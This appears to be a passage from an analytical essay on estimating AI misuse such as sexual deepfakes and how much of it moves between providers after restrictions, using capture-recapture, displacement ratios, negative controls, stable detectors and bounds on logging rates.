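Random sampling can make two lists independent by design. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, did this for cancer recurrences in Georgia. They had an existing list of possible recurrences, and staff checked the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients. If $m$ is the number of cases the existing list flags, $\mathrm{PPV}$ the share of those that are real, $k$ the number of new cases in the random sample and $\psi$ the share of the population in the sample, the estimated total is

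$$\hat N=\mathrm{PPV}\cdot m+\frac{k}{\psi}$$

Suppose B has 100,000 accounts and flags 80 for misuse. Auditors check a random 10% of all accounts. Their sample includes 8 flagged accounts, of which 6 belong to real misusers, and another 14 misusers whom B had not flagged. The estimate is 0.75 × 80 + 14/0.1 = 200 misusers, of whom B had caught 60. This method needs no record of the accounts that B cleared, but it needs accurate reviewers and a complete list of accounts to sample from, so it can't count people who run a model at home.

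### Outcomes that providers do not record

Victims can report a fake nude without knowing which model produced it, so their reports can cover every source, including open-weight models on private computers. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) gives results from a study in 11 countries, in which at least 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (August 2026) is based on British under-18s who reported nude or sexual images of themselves and said the images were fake or manipulated.

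Such data measure the net effect of a restriction but don't show where the misuse went. Combined with the provider's own log, they can still give a displacement ratio:

$$D=1-\frac{p_{\text{all}}}{s\,p_R}$$

Here $p_{\text{all}}$ is the percentage fall in victims' reports, $p_R$ is the percentage fall in misuse on the restricted platform and $s$ is that platform's share of all misuse before the change. In the example, misuse on A falls by 26%, which A's log shows correctly if its logging rate is constant. A has about two thirds of the misuse, so the total would fall by 17% if nobody moved. If victims' reports fall by half that, the ratio is 0.5. The share is the weakest input. If the analyst wrongly puts it at 50% or 80%, the ratio becomes 0.34 or 0.59.

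Victims' reporting habits can change too. A scandal that leads a provider to restrict a feature may also make victims more aware of what happened to them and where to report it. Reports of sexual blackmail to Report Remove, a service for British under-18s, have already passed the total for 2025, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. Better awareness of the service could explain part of such a rise. Repeated surveys that ask everyone the same questions avoid some of this problem, but an annual survey can't show what happened in the weeks after a restriction. Many fraud victims also never learn that the scammer used AI.

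Casualty records from the Iraq War were poor, linking only 3.5% of the airstrikes studied to civilian casualties, so Mukaigawara and colleagues used satellite images as an independent source. At least two people examined historical images of each target, with the estimated blast radius drawn on top, and found civilian structures at more than 15% of the targets. The researchers used the satellite images for their main analysis and repeated it with the casualty records as a check. A study of AI restrictions could similarly use victim surveys for the main result and providers' logs as the check.

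### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that a treatment should not affect. If it changes anyway, something else must be responsible, such as a change in how carefully people look. Suppose A's strict filter blocks fake nudes, and the same classifier also logs forged identity documents, which the filter doesn't block. In normal weeks A logs 20 forgeries, and in strict weeks it logs 30. If the true number of forgeries is constant, the logging rate has risen by half. Dividing the strict weeks' counts of fake nudes by 1.5 changes the logged effect from −2.52 to −10.08. This gives the correct percentage fall, 26%, but not the true number of events, because the control shows only how much the logging rate changed, not the rate itself.

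The control must depend on the same detection process as the outcome of interest. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, criticise a study of patients with high blood potassium that used broken bones as its control. Doctors find high potassium through routine blood tests, whereas a broken bone usually hurts enough that the patient seeks care, so more frequent testing would raise the count of high potassium but not of broken bones. They suggest using another laboratory value, such as cholesterol, as the control. For the same reason, logged phishing emails would be a poor control for fake nudes if a separate text classifier detects the emails.

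A control also fails if the restriction affects it. Some people who forge documents may also make fake nudes and leave A when the filter becomes strict. The number of forgeries would then fall and hide part of the rise in the logging rate. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) warn in *Negative controls and how to use them* that an unchanged control can conceal two opposite biases, and that a control may change for several reasons. They therefore advise researchers to decide in advance what result they will treat as no change. The control must also be common enough. Chance could explain a difference between 20 forgeries in one week and 30 in another, but is unlikely to explain one between 200 and 300 over ten weeks of each kind.

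Núñez and Matthews also describe using the main outcome itself during a period when the treatment can't have worked yet. For example, vaccine researchers compare infections in the first two weeks after vaccination, before antibodies have formed. A provider could have its new classifier record misuse for two weeks without blocking it. Any immediate jump in logged misuse would then come from better detection, provided users didn't know about the coming restriction.

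### Keeping the same detector

Much of the trouble with changing logging rates comes from changing detectors, so a provider can keep one detector version for measurement while it updates the filter that blocks requests. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took about 99,000 text prompts that researchers had scored before September 2020 with Perspective API, Google's tool for detecting toxic language, and scored them again in February 2023. The number scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. A study that used the old version before a restriction and the new version after it could have credited the restriction with almost halving misuse.

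Researchers can keep using the same detector only if they control it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective's developer retrained the tool without version numbers or a list of changes, and will shut it down at the end of 2026. After that, nobody will be able to reproduce or check the old scores.

The logging rate can change even when the detector doesn't. People learn to phrase requests differently, and new image generators leave different traces, so an old detector may miss more each year. If the users who move to B have already learned to evade filters, the detector will miss them more often than B's usual users. Dobi and colleagues also relabel old content when the policy or prompt changes, which makes the whole series comparable again. To do this, a provider must keep the original requests. It could also run the old and new versions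 on the same samples for a few months and check whether they agree about the effect of the restriction.

### Bounds on the displacement ratio

*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) treats under-reported counts as lower bounds on the true ones. The same isn't true of a change in the counts, which can be larger than the true change or have the opposite sign if the logging rate moves. For constant rates, an analyst who can only give a range for each can still bound the displacement ratio:

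$$D=\frac{\ell_R}{\ell_E}\,\tilde D$$

In the example, the observed ratio $\tilde D$ is 0.167. If A logs between 80% and 95% of its misuse and B logs between 20% and 50%, the true ratio is between 0.27 (0.8/0.5 × 0.167) and 0.79 (0.95/0.2 × 0.167). Full displacement would require A's logging rate to be six times B's, for example 0.9 and 0.15. The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

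| Assumed logging rates | Displacement ratio | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.8–0.95, B 0.2–0.5 | 0.27 to 0.79 | −13.9 to −3.3 |
| A 0.8–0.95, B 0.1–0.5 | 0.27 to 1.58 | −13.9 to +9.3 |
| A 0.8–0.95 but possibly different in strict and normal weeks, B 0.2–0.5 | 0.22 to 1.10 | −18.3 to +1.2 |
| A 0.8–0.95, B anything above 0 | At least 0.13, no upper limit | At least −16.4, no upper limit |

In the first row, the restriction reduces total misuse whatever the exact rates are. In the third, the ranges are the same but A's rate may change with the filter, so the analyst can't rule out that total misuse rose. If B's rate could also move freely between 0.2 and 0.5, the effect on B would lie anywhere between −11.2 and +28.8, so even its direction would be unknown. Showing that the rates are stable, with a negative control or an unchanged detector, can therefore be more useful than narrowing the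 range of their possible values. Random error and any hidden cause of the restrictions widen all these bounds. The $\Gamma$ analysis covers hidden causes separately.

The bounds also assume that all displaced misuse went to B. Suppose some went to C, an open-weight model that people run at home without monitoring. C's logged count is zero whether it gained no events or a thousand, and dividing zero by a logging rate of zero is undefined. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes the same point about an automated judge that missed most of the faults in AI agents' conversations. When such a judge flags nothing, reweighting its output cannot recover the true number.

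C may have gained more events than A lost, because someone who used to make one image before running into A's limits may make twenty with a model that has none. The analyst therefore needs evidence from outside the logs to bound C's gain. If a victim survey suggested that C gained at most 5 events a week, the upper bound in the table's first row would rise from 0.79 to 1.11, and the net effect could be as high as +1.7. Without such evidence, the analyst can only report how large the unseen displacement would have to be to change the conclusion. In the least favourable case in that row, the restriction still prevents 3.3 events a week, so 4 additional events a week on C would be enough to reverse the conclusion.

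### What providers would have to share

Analysts would need a dated log of every step that tightened or loosened access, with the cells it applied to and the reasons for it. For each detector, they would need the version, the threshold and the dates of use. They would also need weekly counts, accompanied by audit samples that record each item's label and probability of selection.

Providers would also have to agree on what counts as one event. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) notes that the total counts tips, not unique victims or images. If A counts images and B counts banned accounts, correcting for logging rates will not make their ratio meaningful.

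The main privacy objection is that an audit means reading a random sample of people's conversations, most of them innocent and some very personal. Providers could reduce the intrusion by having a classifier label the sample on their own servers and sharing only the labels, though human reviewers would still have to read some conversations to measure the classifier's errors. Labels aren't enough for capture-recapture, because the analyst has to recognise the same event or person in two organisations' records. File hashes can match exact copies without revealing the content, but they don't match an edited image to its original. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal to possess in many countries, so outside auditors often couldn't receive them. The longer a provider keeps conversations for later relabelling, the more a data breach would expose.

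Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse disclosure. A provider that audits itself thoroughly will report more misuse than a careless rival and may look worse to customers and regulators. Publishing detailed thresholds could help attackers stay just below them, although delaying publication by several months would make the thresholds less useful to attackers. Pinterest publishes its results only in relative terms and keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential, citing regulatory and legal obligations. Relative figures can show whether misuse rose or fell on one platform, but they aren't enough to calculate displacement between two. If misuse falls by 26% on A and rises by 26% on B, the displacement ratio is 0.5 if A started with twice as much misuse as B, but 2 if it started with half as much.

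An independent body could receive the absolute figures in confidence and publish only the ratio and the net effect. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own measurement tools, and think the main obstacle is how little their field values such work, not a lack of technical ability. But a provider that gains users whenever its rivals tighten access would have little reason to share its figures. A regulator could require companies in its jurisdiction to report, but the figures would still leave out foreign services and models that people run at home.
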